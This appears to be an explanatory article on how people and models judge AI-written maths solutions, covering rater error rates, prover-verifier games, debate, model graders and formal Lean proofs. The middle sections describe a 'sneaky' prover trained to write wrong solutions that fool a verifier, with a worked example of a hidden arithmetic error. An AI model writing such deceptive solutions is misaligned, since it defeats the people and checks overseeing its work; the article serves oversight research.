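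More time helps raters who know enough to find a mistake but have not yet applied that knowledge, like the students in Selden and Selden's study, whose judgements improved when they reread. If a solution depends on invariant distributions, a rater who has never heard of them will gain little from another ten minutes unless they can look them up.

Seeding means mixing answers known to be wrong into a rater's ordinary work and counting how many the rater accepts. This directly estimates f and identifies raters who need retraining, but it does not correct any verdict. The estimate is imprecise with few seeds. If a rater's true f is 30%, the estimate's standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 seeded answers and 5 points with 100.

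Seeds also have to be as hard to spot as the model's real mistakes. Suppose raters accept 90% of correct answers, 50% of the model's own wrong answers and 20% of the cruder seeded errors. If 60% of the model's answers are correct, the raters accept 74% of them. Correcting that score with the f of 20% measured on the seeds gives 77%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 74%. Telling raters about the seeds may also make them stricter, so the measured f might not apply to raters who aren't expecting errors.

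### Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write more legible solutions. They used two models from the GPT-4 family. A large prover writes solutions to grade-school word problems, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

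The training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover writes several solutions to each problem in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it should produce correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should produce wrong ones that do.
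3. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's examples for the next round, so that the same trick is less likely to work again.

A solution's reward depends on V, the amount by which its score exceeds the average for the batch. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets −1, whatever its role.

| Role | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +V | −V |
| Sneaky | −V | +V |

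The goal has two parts, completeness and soundness, which correspond to t and f. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, so f must be zero even for the most deceptive ones. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. The proof does not cover real neural networks, so they tested the verifier by training new sneaky provers to attack it. Successful attacks took more training steps in later rounds.

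The mistakes also became subtler. An early sneaky solution to a question about unsold lemonade rambles about what kind of drink lemonade is. A later one is for a problem in which two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that wrong number, so it rounds up to 4 gallons and concludes that each flatmate pays $100. In fact, 3 gallons are enough and each pays $75.

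The relative size of the two models matters. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Training broke down when the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. For example, on a question about a man's age, where the correct answer was 45, the prover wrote a long string of filler phrases and answered "385 dollars".

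### How well people judged these solutions

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could not use scratch paper, a calculator or the internet, and got no feedback on whether their verdicts were right. Each person worked for at most four hours and saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 verdicts.

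Training the prover only to reach correct final answers made its solutions harder to judge. They grew longer, because the prover solved each question in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, although the prover had become much better at mathematics.

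Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' overall accuracy but not t, the share of correct solutions they accepted, or f, the share of incorrect solutions they accepted. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, accuracy is ½ + ½(t − f), so it determines the difference between the two rates but not either rate. If errors doubled from 15% to 30%, for example, t − f would fall from 70 to 40 percentage points. The contractors might have accepted many more incorrect solutions, or rejected many more correct ones because they could not follow them.

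The second possibility is a real concern because the researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but asked the contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a nonsensical solution with the right final answer would have made a sensible decision but been marked wrong. The 45-second time limit may also have caused part of the drop in accuracy, because a person reading 240 words a minute can read only 180 words in that time and could not have finished longer solutions.

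The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors, given a minute per solution, became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The main experiment did not include sneaky solutions, so it supports the claim that training can make an honest model's work easier to judge, but not that training protects people from a model that has learned to deceive them.

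The contractors could almost certainly have solved these problems with enough time, so the time limit was a proxy for a lack of expertise. Legibility training might help a true non-expert less, because a clearly written step can still rest on a theorem the reader does not know. Legibility training also requires problems with known answers, which are scarce in research mathematics.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

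Training a model to write solutions that are easier to check made it less accurate than training it for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI's summary, the prover-verifier game achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies in that study at 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone.

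Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and has to keep the solver's final answer. Using small open models and 1,024 test problems, they found:

| System | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
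| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it preserved almost all of the accuracy. The ordinary game may also have done poorly because Kim and Lee did not let its prover reason privately before writing its solution. They found the translator's later outputs shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people could judge them more accurately.

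A faithful translator also keeps the solver's mistakes, and here the solver was wrong on 43% of problems. On those problems, the translator loses up to about 1.7 points for a write-up that the verifier scores as more convincing than average, and 2 points for a less convincing one. The reward discourages the most persuasive defences of a wrong answer but doesn't encourage the translator to expose the mistake, so a non-expert could end up reading a tidier version of the same error.

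### Model-written critiques and debate

Given a critique, a rater can check one objection instead of searching for mistakes. For example, a reader who has missed the flaw in a proof that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p needs only the hint "try p = 2" to find it.

Assistance of this kind can change both error rates. Take a rater with t = 90% and f = 60%, and a critic that correctly identifies the mistake in 70% of the wrong answers the rater would have accepted. If the rater understands the objection 80% of the time, f falls to 26%. But if the critic also raises a false objection to 40% of the correct answers the rater would have accepted, and the rater is persuaded by 30% of these objections, t falls to 79%. These rates are invented, and a real critic may be least accurate where the rater most needs help. Raters may also take the lack of an objection as approval, which would raise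 f on the mistakes the critic misses.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Kirchner and colleagues review earlier trials, which had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues to the judge for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debaters trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert judges, both human and machine.

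These debate trials mainly used questions about a story, and debaters could support their claims with verified quotations from it. A judge who lacks only the text can settle a dispute by reading the quoted passage. In mathematics, both sides may quote the same theorem but disagree about whether it applies, and the judge does not know who is right. Debate should work best when it narrows the dispute to something the judge can check, such as a calculation or a counterexample. If the debate ends on a claim that needs specialist knowledge, the judge has to decide by which side sounds better.

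### Answer matching and model graders

A program that compares final answers removes the rater's judgement, and on problems with a single known answer it makes few mistakes about whether a submitted answer is right. But it does not check the reasoning, so it also accepts right answers supported by unsound arguments, and such answers were common in Guo and colleagues' data.

Language models can also grade the reasoning, and like any other rater, each has its own t and f. Liang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on the answers in MathDebugger and published each model's accuracy and F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of correct answers that the model accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. If e is the share of verdicts that are wrong and F is the F1 score, then eF / (2(1 − F)) is the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted, and t and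 f follow from that. The last two columns of the table show t and f calculated this way for the 1,200 harder answers, 447 of which were wrong.

| Grader | Accuracy | t | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 88% | 41% |
| OpenAI o1 | 78.6% | 79% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.5% | 72% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.1% | 91% | 51% |

The four accuracies lie within about four points of each other, but Qwen accepts more than twice as many wrong answers as o3. Ranking graders by accuracy would put GPT-4o above o3, although o3 makes half as many false acceptances as GPT-4o. Skill at solving problems did not guarantee skill at checking answers. A version of Qwen2.5-72B specialised for mathematics judged these answers with 71.7% accuracy, lower than the general version.

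Newer models are probably better graders, and they can be useful for comparing systems even when their individual verdicts are unreliable. In *RMA*, three models from different companies scored proofs from two versions of a proof-writing system, giving averages of 8.5 and 6.6 out of 10. Mathematicians who did not know which version had written each proof also preferred the first, passing 25 of its 30 proofs and 16 of 30 from the second. However, one of the three graders was the model that the system ran on, and a model may miss errors when grading that it made when writing. Before replacing non-expert raters with a model, researchers would need to measure its f on expert-labelled mistakes from the system it will grade.

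### Formal proofs and the statement they prove

Formal checking gives the strongest protection against an invalid step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, a rater does not have to follow the argument. Someone still has to check the proof for loopholes. *RMA* counted 213 of 300 formal problems as solved after excluding proofs that used Lean's placeholder for a missing argument or added axioms.

A person also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Gold Standards*, found mismatches even in widely used datasets whose formal statements people had already validated. One problem asks for the smallest value of

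(9x² sin² x + 4) / (x sin x), for x between 0 and π,

which is 12. The formal version says only that the expression is never less than 12. That is true, but it leaves out the claim that the expression ever equals 12. A statement that it is never less than 5 would be just as provable, and 5 is not the smallest value.

Another problem is to prove that the greatest lower bound of a set A is minus the least upper bound of −A, the set of its negatives. The formal version omits the first minus sign, so for A = {1, 2} it implies that 1 = −1. Anyone who tries to prove this false statement will fail and may discover the mistake. The version about the minimum is more dangerous because it can be proved, and Lean will accept the proof.

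Reading formal statements takes its own expertise. Zhang and colleagues asked two people to rank three formal versions of each of 100 mathematical statements. The evaluators agreed on 70.0% of pairs of versions for one dataset and 68.7% for another with more advanced mathematics. Model judges that scored specific properties, such as whether a version preserved the original's quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), agreed with each evaluator about as often as the evaluators agreed with each other. On the advanced dataset, GPT-5.4 agreed with the two evaluators on 75.3% and 70.7% of pairs. A model could therefore serve as a second reader, but agreement at this level is too low to settle whether a particular formal version is faithful to the original.

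In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with Lean proofs and some without. Readers of a manuscript with a Lean proof can concentrate on the main statement and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page of a much longer argument. A manuscript without one needs ordinary refereeing. First Proof's organisers brought together about 30 specialists to judge 39 solutions, and refereeing just a tenth of the 722 manuscripts in the same way would take nearly twice as much work.
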